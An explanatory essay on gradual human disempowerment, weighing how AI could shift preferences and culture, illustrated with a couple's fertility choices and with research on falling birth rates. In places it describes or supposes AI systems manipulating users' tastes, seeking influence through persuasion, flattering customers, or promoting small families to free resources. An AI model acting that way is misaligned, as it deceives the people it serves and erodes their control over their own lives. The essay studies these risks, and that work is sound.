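# Gradual Human Disempowerment Through Shaped Preferences Rather Than Force

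## What does it mean to lose power through one's own preferences?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without anyone seizing control. The term comes from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where most scenarios involve people misusing AI or an AI system seizing control by surprise. In the gradual version, machines become better or cheaper than people at one task after another, people hand the tasks over, and institutions that used to depend on people stop depending on them.

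*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the term, distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well, possibly better than now, but have less and less influence over what happens around them. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs, for instance because machines outbid them for land and energy.

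People might protest as they lose power, but they might also accept the loss because their preferences had changed along with their circumstances. AI systems might alter what people like, or what they have an incentive to do, until people willingly took a smaller part in running society or had fewer children. The closest precedent is the fall in birth rates, a large demographic change that happened mostly by choice.

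### One child instead of two

A couple who want two children might have only one because an official has told them that the state would take a second child away. They still want two, and they know what is stopping them.

A higher rent could have the same result. A flat with another bedroom now costs more than they can spare, so they stay where they are and stop at one. The rent is an incentive, meaning a cost or reward attached to an option, which can change behaviour while preferences stay the same. The couple want a second child as much as ever, but having one now means giving up more of the other things they want. (The border with force is blurry. A ruinous fine for a second child is formally a price, and most people would call it a threat.)

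Or suppose the couple read that a second child usually wrecks a marriage, and they believe it even though it is false. They still want a happy family and are only mistaken about how to get one.

Finally, their preferences may have changed. They already have one child and decide against another because they have come to like the quiet evenings and long trips that some of their child-free friends enjoy. No official has threatened them, their rent is the same, and they have no false beliefs about parenthood. A preference is a lasting disposition to choose or value one thing over another, as distinct from a belief about facts.

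The birth register looks identical in all four cases. It shows one child, two parents and a date.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine undoing the cause. If the threat ended, the rent fell or the couple learned that their belief was false, they would have their second child, provided they were still young enough. If their tastes have changed, there is no comparable cause to undo. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes much the same distinction. It defines changing preferences as changing what people want while their surroundings, including their information, stay constant. In the post's example, a video site introduces a viewer to a new channel. The viewer may then watch everything on it, and so become easier to predict, but they have only learned that the channel exists and don't want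 anything new.

One kind of change is hard to classify as a change in belief or in taste. In *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under human control, Stuart Russell (2019) separates preference change from preference update, which happens when people who were unsure of their own preferences learn more about them through experience. If the couple look after a friend's newborn for a month and discover that they cannot stand it, they have learned something about themselves, and arguably their tastes were the same all along. An outside observer would find this very hard to distinguish from a taste that somebody or something has put there.

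One of the four causes can also turn into another. An incentive, for example, can become a taste without anyone intending it. Suppose the rent stays high for ten years, most couples in the district stop at one child, and daily life there becomes organised around small families. The rent then falls, and couples still stop at one. Russell makes a similar observation about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. If the new behaviour persists once the nudge has gone, something in the person has changed, either their underlying preferences or the way they turn preferences into action. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe preference change as an externality of behaviour change, meaning a side effect that whoever set out to change the behaviour did not take into account.

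Of the four, only the threat is coercion. The other three leave people free in the ordinary sense, and all three matter for disempowerment by consent, but changed tastes are the hardest to deal with because the people affected no longer object. The couple with the high rent can complain and vote for cheaper housing. The deceived couple will be angry if they learn the truth. The couple whose tastes have changed have nothing to complain about, although they might have objected strongly if someone had proposed the change to them beforehand. Russell asks why someone who prefers A to B would agree to an experience that they know will make them prefer B to A. In most cases, people are probably never asked. Whether they have lost anything once their preferences change is an ethical question. Franklin and colleagues leave room for both answers by distinguishing permissible preference change from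 manipulation.

### Influence and numbers, drift and strategy

The example so far has been about births, but having a smaller family is not in itself a loss of power. A population could halve and keep full control of its affairs, or it could stay the same size or grow while machines took over every important decision. So something that shrinks a population need not reduce its influence, and something that reduces its influence need not shrink it.

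Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. On that argument, a shrinking population might have less leverage if machines do the work of the missing people. If machines cannot do that work, the remaining workers become scarce and may have more leverage.

A second distinction is whether anyone intends the result. Preference shaping is any process, planned or not, by which an outside influence changes what a person wants. Preference drift is a slow shift across a population, made up of many such changes, that no one chose as a whole. In a deliberate strategy, an AI system or its owners choose a change in tastes because it will reduce people's influence or their numbers. Combining the two distinctions gives four scenarios, each illustrated here with the same couple.

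| | Nobody plans the result | An AI system or its owners plan the result |
|---|---|---|
| **People lose influence** | *Unplanned loss of influence.* The couple let AI assistants handle their money, their child's schooling and how they vote, because they enjoy being free of it all. So does everyone else. | *Deliberate loss of influence.* The company behind the assistants cultivates this enjoyment, so that nobody will want to contest its control. |
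| **People become fewer** | *Unplanned loss of numbers.* The couple find AI entertainment and company so agreeable that a second child loses its appeal. The makers only wanted subscribers. | *Deliberate loss of numbers.* An AI system whose objective requires land and energy promotes small families, since fewer people will use less of both. |

The right-hand column excludes any case in which the loss of influence or of births is a by-product, even if a company works very hard to change its customers' habits and tastes. Such cases belong on the left, which therefore includes a good deal of deliberate commercial persuasion. It also includes a learning algorithm that shifts what users like, if the algorithm selects that shift because it brings more clicks. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Others can expose or stop the author of a strategy, but drift results from the actions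 of many participants, most of whom have decent reasons for what they are doing.

The scenarios can also occur together. A population that has gradually left its decisions to machines would be an easier target for someone who plans to take power.

### Counting births and copying customs

Demographers usually summarise births by the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's birth rates at every age. To calculate it they divide the year's births to women of each age by the number of women of that age, and add up the results:

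TFR = f(15) + f(16) + … + f(49),

where f(25), for example, is births per woman among 25-year-olds this year. The woman in the definition is imaginary. Real women pass through these ages over some thirty-five years, during which the rates change.

This makes the TFR sensitive to timing. Imagine a country where every woman has two children, at 25 and 28. Then, starting with women born in a certain year, everyone has them three years later, at 28 and 31. For six years, women no longer give birth at 25 and don't yet give birth at 31, so only 28-year-olds have babies. The TFR drops from 2 to 1 for those six years and then returns to 2, even though every woman still ends up with two children.

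Cohort fertility, the number of children that women born in the same years end up having, would not have changed at all in this country. Its drawback is that nobody can know the final figure until the women are past childbearing age. The register does not show whether the couple with one child have stopped or are only waiting.

Replacement fertility is the TFR at which a generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 where few children die. It is a little above two because slightly more boys than girls are born, and because some girls die before they can have children. If every couple did as the couple in the example did, and the TFR settled at 1, each generation would be a little under half the size of the one before, so 1,000 people would be followed by about 480, then about 230.

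Researchers in the tradition of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson describe how ways of living spread in terms of cultural variants, which are competing ideas, values or practices that people can copy from one another. Examples include recipes, religions and the custom of stopping at one child. Kulveit and colleagues adopt this view and note that some variants spread because they benefit the people who take them up, while others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or coercing people to take part. A variant can therefore spread without benefiting the people who adopt it. The couple's friends may copy the one-child household because it looks pleasant, regardless of how many descendants it leaves anyone. A large part of Kulveit and colleagues' case concerns what happens when machines also copy cultural variants.

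### Where the idea came from

The fear of comfortable dependence is older than computers. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), which Russell retells, people rely on a machine for every need while understanding it less and less. Most versions of this fear now discussed in AI research date from 2019.

In his March 2019 LessWrong post *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano offered an alternative to the picture of a malicious AI catching its makers off guard. The first half of the post concerns measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what people can achieve on goals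 that are easy to measure and on goals that are not. Companies would pursue profit, and police forces a reported sense of security, by means that increasingly diverged from what people cared about. In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper," people would notice and patch the measures for a while. Eventually the patching would become too complicated for human reasoning, and there might be no particular moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

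In the terms used above, this is an unplanned loss of influence, and it works more through beliefs than through tastes. Christiano's investors, for example, end up among advisers who manipulate them into thinking that their money has affected the world. The second half of the post comes closer to describing a deliberate loss of influence. It concerns AI systems that do seek influence, and it mentions "bloodless revolutions" in which they prevail by legal means or by manipulation. The story is not especially gentle, though. In the comments, Christiano conceded that "influence" probably gives readers the wrong idea, since he meant it to include control of the military. Another commenter, Wei Dai, proposed adding a scenario in which AI-powered propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane. Christiano considered that a different problem from the one he was describing, which was the failure to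 build AI that tries to do what its operators intend.

Russell's book, published later in 2019, puts preferences at the centre. Russell argues that an intelligent machine would deliberately modify what humans want "to make the preferences easier to satisfy." His example is software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks. He argues that it gets more clicks by making users more predictable than by serving the tastes they already have. He presents this as already happening, and the forum question about recommender systems arose from doubt about whether it was. He repeated the concern in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) brought it into technical research, treating it as an incentive that designers should estimate before they release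 a system.

*Human Compatible* also describes a second way people could lose power, one that requires no manipulation. Knowledge survives only if each generation learns it. Once machines can store that knowledge and use it to run things, years of study may look pointless to any one person, and if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices ruin something everyone shares. He compares the outcome to being passengers on an endless cruise run by machines.

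Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025 and extended the argument to the economy, culture and the state at once. They argue that these systems serve people for two reasons: people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought to function. AI that replaces this work and thought weakens both the steering and the dependence, even if no AI system seeks power.

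Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. This creates a difficulty, because a society can improve by that measure either by supplying more of what people want or by bringing people to want what it supplies. The abstract of the original paper refers to systems aligned with human "interests". *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses "preferences" in the same sentence, which makes the difficulty plainer. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge it in a footnote, granting that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and that much of what people value would have made no sense to earlier societies. They reply that one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects human welfare, even if the preferences themselves came from culture.

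## Why might culture stop serving people once AI takes part in it?

A custom lasts only while someone practises it and someone else picks it up. Until recently, only people could do either, so culture depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues base the cultural part of their argument on that dependence.

1. Cultural variants have needed human hosts. A recipe or a rule about marriage disappears if nobody remembers it, and even a book does nothing until a person reads it.
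2. Variants that helped their hosts therefore tended to spread, since people who are healthy and well fed have more chances to pass on what they know.
3. There was also a limit on harm. A community with ruinous customs grew poorer or smaller and lost out to its neighbours, and the customs went with it.
4. AI can do much of what the hosts did. It can write songs and arguments, pass them on in conversation, and select which of them people (or other AI systems) see next.
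5. People have reasons to let it, so machines take over a growing part of the making and sharing of culture.
6. Variants can then persist without doing people any good, and a variant that ruins a community can outlive it. Both protections weaken.

Culture might stop serving people partly because AI companions, which are chatbots used for friendship, romance or emotional support, can supply affection and attention at any hour for very little money. These have always been scarce because the people who give them get tired and have lives of their own. Societies also lack defences, since they have had only a few years to develop customs about chatbots, compared with centuries for drink and gambling. Network effects add to the pressure, because some things become more useful to each person as others take them up. If most of a teenager's friends plan their weekends through an AI system, a teenager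 who refuses to use it gets left out.

Faster change makes the missing defences a bigger problem. People usually learn to resist a new temptation by watching what happened to those who gave in, which takes years and sometimes a generation. If AI systems produce and discard variants of a temptation within days, it may have changed before anyone has learned from it. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doubts that culture would change as radically as this suggests. He argues that big changes often happen because an older generation dies off, and he expects people to live much longer.

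Relative disempowerment in culture might be very pleasant. People could have better stories and livelier company than anyone has now, but almost no influence over how culture developed. They might need AI to explain much of it to them, which Davidson thinks would be fine. Absolute disempowerment would mean that culture worked against people's survival, for instance because most of the arguments in circulation were for giving land and energy to machines. Davidson concedes that AI would remove one obstacle to this. A movement that preaches human extinction is now at a disadvantage because it needs living followers to compete with other groups, but it would no longer need them once machines did the work. He still expects such a movement to fail to win support, because humans have strong instincts against dying and, in his view, will own most of the wealth.

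The economy and the state could also push culture away from serving people. If people earn less, producers of culture have less reason to please them, and a state that needs neither their labour nor their taxes has less reason to teach children that every citizen counts. Culture in turn affects the other two. Voters who think of AI systems as friends may grant them property, and managers who have automated their firms will welcome a philosophy that justifies it. Jan Kulveit, first author of the original paper, complains in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that critics examine one system at a time. They expect the state to make up for lost wages, democratic culture to hold the state accountable, and regulation or the market to protect culture. He finds each answer reasonable alone, but the same fall in reliance on humans weakens all the systems at once.

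### How strong was the old protection?

Falling birth rates are a problem for step 3. The custom of stopping at one child shrinks any group that adopts it, yet small families had spread across much of the world long before chatbots. Competition between communities may have been good at removing customs that killed people quickly, but less good at removing one that leaves people rich and healthy with one child each, because others can see the wealth and health now, while the population decline takes decades to show.

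Researchers also dispute how much competition between groups explains human cooperation. Richerson and colleagues have argued that cultural group selection, in which groups with better customs displace others, is essential to explaining it. In a published comment on that work, *The sketch is blank*, Krasnow and Delton reply that there is no evidence that it plays an essential role.

If the protection in step 3 was always weak, AI removes less than the argument supposes. Step 2 is stronger, because even the one-child household depends on people who live well enough for their friends to envy them, whereas a cultural variant that machines can carry would not.

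Davidson objects mainly to step 6. AI systems may come to dominate the supply of culture, but people with money would still dominate the demand. He accepts that some products, such as TikTok today, exploit psychological weaknesses. But he argues that people who succumb will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose what helps them flourish will gain status, and others will copy them.

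Kulveit replied in the comments that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely sets them. On this view, whoever dominates cultural production also shapes the demand that was supposed to constrain it. He pointed to anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that he says influence right-wing discussion in the United States and even Elon Musk's views. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture, and so would still control this influence on their preferences.

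Another commenter drew a more hopeful lesson from the French court, which read Voltaire although he mocked aristocrats. The commenter suggested that courtiers put up with him because few writers were as witty. With AI, wit becomes plentiful. If groups friendly to humans funded only 1% of the systems making content, those systems might still produce material about as engaging as the rest, and people could pick whichever they preferred.

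This helps if people's preferences still favour their own side. Davidson's appeal to status has a similar limit. It should work against habits that leave people unemployed and miserable, but a prosperous couple with one child is doing well by ordinary standards, and so is a manager who has handed every tedious decision to an AI system. If people copy those who visibly do well, they will copy these habits too, and the harm will appear only when most people have them.

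### Drift without machines

The economist Robin Hanson thinks culture lost its protection against maladaptive change well before AI. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he begins with a case in which copying works. Someone who wants more fish can see who catches the most and reasonably guess which of their habits affect the catch. People can try new methods easily and without being punished, so good methods spread. Hanson thinks most technology and business practice still improves this way.

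Norms about marriage or schooling are harder to improve. People cannot easily tell which of a successful person's habits made them successful, so they copy nearly all of them, a tendency researchers call prestige bias. One person also cannot easily try out a different norm, because others punish deviance. Norms are therefore tested mainly through competition between whole cultures, which works only if there are many separate cultures and some of them fail.

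Even this would do little harm if people kept the norms their ancestors had tested. Hanson argues that they keep changing them, mostly through struggles for prestige within the culture, which have little to do with how well a norm works. He does not expect reasoning to correct this because, on his reading of the research, people often use it to justify choices they have already made by other means.

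According to Hanson's *Our Big Oops* (2025), the world of three centuries ago had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly wiped out the poorly adapted ones. These cultures were replaced by a few hundred national cultures, and then by something close to a single worldwide elite culture. The world is now so rich and peaceful that cultures rarely die out. The world economy also doubles in less than twenty years, so norms have more change to adapt to, while much less corrects them when they become harmful. Some norms drift at random. Others move back towards what Hanson considers forager habits, with more leisure and travel, less religion and fewer children.

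The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, and it acts slowly. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that doubles every twenty years, while the rest of the population stays the same size. The group would become the majority after ten doublings, or two hundred years. Hanson expects something like this from the Amish and the Haredim, two insular religious communities, after a long decline in population and innovation elsewhere.

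*How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* uses answers from five language models to estimate how much the correction of mistakes has slowed. The median answer was that correction now takes about 5.5 times as long, so a mistake that once took 50 years to correct would now take about 275. The models had no measurements to go on, so the figure is only a guess.

Hanson's explanation of why culture stops serving people does not depend on AI. He worries that selection has become too weak, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that it will favour the wrong things. They disagree most about what AI might do next. Hanson thinks human-level AI could strengthen selection again, but only if AI systems were free to evolve their own cultures independently of human ones. Kulveit and colleagues see that independence as the danger, because the surviving cultures would be those that suited machines.

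One reader of Hanson's *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* thought fertility was an odd choice of evidence. Women can now earn as much as men, children bring in less money, and fewer children die, and the reader thought these changes explained falling birth rates better than culture did. The reader added that Japan did not cut its birth rate just to copy Western values. If the reader is right, Hanson's clearest example of cultural drift is mostly a response to incentives.

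A forum post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, raises a different difficulty, which is that it is unclear for whom drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. Hanson seems to regret the loss of a liberal, inventive culture that he happens to value. In the comments he more or less agreed. He wrote that people who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall, and that he takes the outside view to show people that their own culture is under threat. This answers the post, but it also means that calling a way of life "maladaptive" is a judgment about how long it is likely to last, and implies very little about whether it is good for the people living it.

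Ivan Vendrov, who interviewed Hanson and agrees that modern culture is badly adapted, doubts the forecast of collapse. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift* he calls the predicted fall in innovation the weakest part of the argument. Hanson bases that prediction on economic models in which fewer people have fewer new ideas, but Charles Jones, who wrote the paper Hanson relies on, says its results are not a forecast. Vendrov also quotes Boyd and Richerson, who think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. He grants that machines could replace the missing innovators if human-level AI became cheap in time, but he doubted this would happen within the next fifty to a hundred years. Vendrov found that timeline very pessimistic, and AI progress since then has made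 it harder to defend.

These replies weaken the forecast more than they weaken the point about variety. If a few AI models end up advising most of the world on how to live, there will be even fewer independent cultures to learn from.

### An idea that could spread against its hosts' interest

AI successionism is the view that AI systems should replace humans. If people acted on it, few ideas could do more harm to their own believers, although philosophers disagree about whether a peaceful replacement would be bad. Kulveit doubts the view, but his paper *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) examines why it might spread rather than whether it is true.

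Kulveit thinks the idea that AI is humanity's rightful heir appeals to people because it relieves a painful tension. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Other people are sad that machines may outdo them at everything they are proud of, or have learned from centuries of growth to expect progress to turn out well. If AI is the rightful heir, the builders are heroes and the loss is a natural stage of history. Kulveit notes that people can also relieve the tension in more ordinary ways, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for the good side to build AI first.

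Many of the ideas behind successionism already existed. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has compared AI to children who grow into beings of their own. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals have made many people wary of favouring their own kind, so a successionist can present loyalty to humanity as another prejudice.

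Davidson suggests how the belief that AI deserves the future anyway might also benefit the groups that hold it. In his example, each group can raise its relative status by 5% over twenty years, but doing so adds 1% to the risk of catastrophe afterwards. Groups that accept this trade get ahead of groups that refuse, and the belief makes the trade easier to accept. He doubts that most people would accept it once they expected to live long and comfortable lives.

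AI systems can now help spread the idea. Kulveit describes chatbot personas that claim to be conscious, form close bonds with users and often promote a partnership between humans and AI. But companies want harmless assistants and often instruct them to deny being conscious, so the mainstream assistants of 2025 passed on milder versions of it. Even the wilder personas, in Kulveit's account, spread by convincing humans that they deserve moral consideration. So step 4 has only partly happened, because machines write and pass on the idea but it still depends on human hosts.

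In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one reader objected that this kind of explanation could discredit almost any belief. For example, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that fears about AI appeal to people partly because they enjoy having a momentous secret, but few people with those fears would accept that as a refutation. Kulveit answered that successionism calls for a special explanation because it neither predicts anything nor solves a practical problem. He also argued that ethics and the long-run future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. He conceded that belief in AI risk is also a somewhat strange case.

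Another commenter complained that people who explain their opponents' ideas in this way seldom make predictions that could turn out false. Kulveit's essay does imply one. He says that the tension is strongest among people close to AI development, so successionism should be more common among them than among equally well-informed people further away. He gives no figures for either group, so the essay describes a plausible mechanism but does not show that it is operating.

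### Would a faithful assistant prevent it?

Davidson argues that people could protect themselves with honest advice. If developers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, anyone could have a truthful assistant that warned them when a product or an ideology would reduce their influence. He thinks this applies especially to the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, because they would know what was coming and would be few enough to agree to stop it. The slow pace should also help, because people could study the problem as it developed. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

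Kulveit responds by asking whom the assistant would be faithful to. Powerful companies or governments train the leading models, and by the time one of them can build a superhuman assistant, weaker AI will already have changed what that institution rewards. An AI system that serves a state does not necessarily serve the person who leads that state. Kulveit compares that person to the British king, who no longer has much say in how taxes are used, though officials still collect them in his name. A commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were both beheaded.

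In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Kulveit. He treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if each AI system is aligned to its user and developer, because people would keep voluntarily giving AI more power.

Davidson also tried to argue the other side. In his version, customers prefer assistants that flatter them, and companies stop offering assistants that are frank about certain subjects because frankness makes the companies look bad. A minority keeps its truthful AI, but everyone else hears its warnings as insults. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still did not think it was a very large threat. Customers can check much of what an assistant tells them, and he expects honesty about those things to carry over to the rest.

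Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks the danger remains if AI is aligned only in the sense that it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson replied that with such AI he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power.

Even an assistant that served only its user would face a problem once the user's preferences had changed. The couple who have come to like their quiet evenings might ask theirs to plan the next ten years. It could truthfully tell them that they once wanted a second child, and that the entertainment they enjoy helped change their minds. They might be interested to hear this and still ask it to book another long trip. To do more than inform them, the assistant would have to give weight to what they used to want or to what they would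 want after long reflection, and someone would have to decide which.

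## Why have birth rates fallen where nobody was forced?

Most couples who stop at one or two children do so without being ordered to, and so many now stop there that humanity may no longer be replacing itself. The latest edition of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, from 2024, puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts the 1950 rate at about 5 and reports that two-thirds of people now live in countries where two adults have fewer than two children on average.

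The lowest national fertility rates are below 1. The journalist Ben Aris reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) that Singapore's rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, from 1.24 a decade earlier, and that South Korea's is still around 0.8 after two years of increases. Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. In Derek Thompson's interview *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde puts Thailand at 0.8 and Colombia at 1.1. He recalls that Guatemala's rate was about 3.9 about twenty years ago and thinks it is now below 2.

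China is the main exception to "nobody was forced", but force explains less of its fall in birth rates than its reputation suggests. Its fertility rate fell from 6 to about 2.75 births per woman during the 1970s, before the one-child policy began in 1980. The government was already campaigning for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, with severe penalties. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, summarises a study in which Babiarz and colleagues estimate that this campaign accounts for about 31% of the decline before 1980.

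### Are the UN's projections too high?

The United Nations expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and then to shrink slightly by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity is probably below replacement already. They expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. (A population goes on growing for decades after its fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children and have not yet died.)

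The global replacement rate is nearer 2.20 children per woman than 2.1, because more girls die young in poor countries. Aris reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put current fertility at roughly 2.20, a few hundredths below the UN's figure. They and the UN differ much more about the future. The UN's central projection is that global fertility will fall below replacement in about two decades.

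Recent birth counts favour the UN's critics. In 37 countries, births were 9.3% below what the UN had projected. For South Korea in 2023, the UN expected 350,000 births and there were 230,000. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that an institution that spent sixty years warning of a population bomb finds it hard to say there isn't one. That is a guess about motives, and his case doesn't need it. His own forecast nearly matches the UN's low-fertility scenario, and the UN has moved closer to his view. It now gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, compared with about 30% a decade ago.

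Nobody can date the crossing exactly because, as Fernández-Villaverde concedes, the data are thinnest in sub-Saharan Africa. Better data may be slow to arrive. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), from The Overpopulation Project, a group that favours smaller populations, reports that the UN has postponed the next revision of its population estimates to 2027, partly because of aid cuts.

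### Children became more expensive

Economists have traditionally explained falling births through prices, and the standard model comes from Gary Becker, who began applying the economics of household spending to children in 1960. In a simple version, parents divide their income *I* between children and everything else:

*n* × *q* + *z* = *I*,

where *n* is the number of children, *q* is what the parents spend on each, and *z* is what they spend on other things. Parents care about both *n* and *q*, and the two are linked. Another child costs *q*, so parents who have raised their spending from $8,000 to $12,000 a year per child face a price for the next child that is 50% higher. Spending another $1,000 on every child costs *n* thousand dollars, so it is cheaper for parents who have fewer. A modest rise in the rewards of schooling can therefore start a larger shift from many children to few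 expensive ones.

Children also take time. If a child needs *t* hours of care a year from a parent who could earn *w* an hour, the full cost of the child is *q* + *wt*. For 1,000 hours, *wt* is $10,000 at a wage of $10 and $30,000 at a wage of $30. Higher wages also raise the family's income, which on its own would allow more children, so the model predicts fewer births only where the higher cost of time outweighs the effect of the extra income. Becker expected this mainly when women's wages rose, because mothers did most of the child care.

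The model fits a good deal of history, as well as what Fernández-Villaverde calls an educational arms race. He considers this race especially severe in China, Korea and Japan, where parents expect to pay for many years of competitive schooling.

It explains recent declines less well. Across rich countries, fertility used to be lower where more women had jobs, but Kearney and Levine (2026) find in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* that this is no longer true. Research they cite on the United States in the 2000s found that a $10,000 rise in home prices increased births by 5% among homeowners and reduced them by 2.4% among everyone else. In studies of individual families, extra income raises births, and so do some government payments, but the effects are too small to account for the decline.

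The wage argument also doesn't easily explain who has stopped having children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women, whose time is worth least in wages. A defender of Becker could answer that service jobs have given many of these women a decent wage for the first time. That may be right for Mexico or Brazil, but it doesn't explain the latest decline in the United States, which had a service economy well before then.

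### Other things became more important

The rival explanation is that people came to want different lives. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. In the 1980s Ron Lesthaeghe and Dirk van de Kaa proposed a second transition, in which people who no longer worry much about survival put more weight on independence and self-fulfilment. They marry later or not at all, more of them live together unmarried, and fertility settles below replacement level. Researchers have used the theory to help explain why birth rates stay low or very low after the first transition ends.

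The most developed recent account of this kind is Kearney and Levine's working paper *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025, revised January 2026). They call the change "shifting priorities". They argue that parenthood has become less central to adult life because norms about work, child-rearing and gender have changed and because there is so much else to do. Travel is easier, entertainment is better, and careers have become part of people's identity. Parents are also expected to put more time into each child, and in some countries women's paid work has grown faster than men's share of the childcare. They suggest that economists should now treat paid work as the default for women and having children as optional, reversing the older assumption.

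NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* (2025), a summary of the working paper, draws its main evidence from following women by year of birth in Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and the United States. American women born between 1968 and 1982 had children at much the same pace as one another. Those born from 1983 to 1987, who reached adulthood around 2007, had fewer children throughout their twenties and thirties, and the next two groups also fell behind the older women. This differs from what one might expect if childcare had become more expensive in a particular year, when women of 22 and women of 38 would have reacted at about the same time. In all six countries, close to half or more of the women in the youngest groups were still childless at 30.

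Some of those women are only postponing children. American women born between 1973 and 1977 had 2.21 children on average, which is above replacement, so the American decline shows up only among women who may not have finished having children. Kearney and Levine reply that the gaps are already so large that later births are unlikely to close them, particularly since conceiving gets harder with age.

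The pattern would look much the same if something that began around 2007 had affected young women most, because a woman's year of birth is the current year minus her age. Kearney and Levine acknowledge that large and lasting changes in prices might alter the plans of people just starting adult life.

They also cite a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 71% of American adults rated an enjoyable career as very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while 26% said the same of having children. A single poll cannot show whether preferences have changed, but Chinese survey data provide better evidence that they have. According to a study that Thompson cites, the share of young Chinese women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023.

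Childlessness explains only part of the decline. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* reports that Geruso and Spears compared women born in 1956 with women born in 1976 across a group of mostly rich countries and found that childlessness accounted for 37% of the fall. The rest came from mothers having fewer children.

### Why prices and tastes are hard to separate

Economists distrust changed tastes as an explanation because any fall in births can be attributed to people wanting fewer children, and any rise to their wanting more. Kearney and Levine acknowledge this problem in the 2025 version of their work, in a passage that Sex, Drugs and Economics quotes in *The economics of fertility in high-income countries* (2025).

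In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed explaining changes in behavior by changes in prices and incomes, while assuming that tastes are stable and much the same for everyone. Some of these prices are hidden. On their view, people ultimately want the enjoyment they produce from a concert ticket or a free evening, using time, money and skill. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more enjoyment from an hour of it. Their taste for enjoyment hasn't changed, but the hidden price of getting it from music has fallen, because the same enjoyment now takes less time and money.

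Suppose the couple with the quiet evenings have 40 free hours a week and each child takes 15 of them. They value a first child at 60 points and a second at 35, and these values never change. An hour of leisure is worth 2 points at first, so having a child means giving up 30 points of leisure, and they have two. Then leisure improves, and each hour of it becomes worth more to them.

| Enjoyment from an hour of leisure | Leisure given up for each child | Children they choose |
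|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 30 points | 2 |
| 3 points | 45 points | 1 |
| 5 points | 75 points | 0 |

Their wages, rent and love of children are the same in every row. When leisure is worth 3 points an hour, having one child gives them 60 points from the child and 75 from their remaining 25 hours, for a total of 135. A second child would lower the total to 125, so they are right to stop at one by their own standard, which has not changed.

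An observer who saw only the couple's behaviour could equally say that their tastes had changed, since they used to prefer a second child to 15 hours of leisure and now prefer the leisure. Taking the better leisure away might not settle the question. If the couple went back to wanting two children, the price account would look right. But if they didn't, Stigler and Becker could reply that the couple had become skilled at enjoying their evenings and still had that skill.

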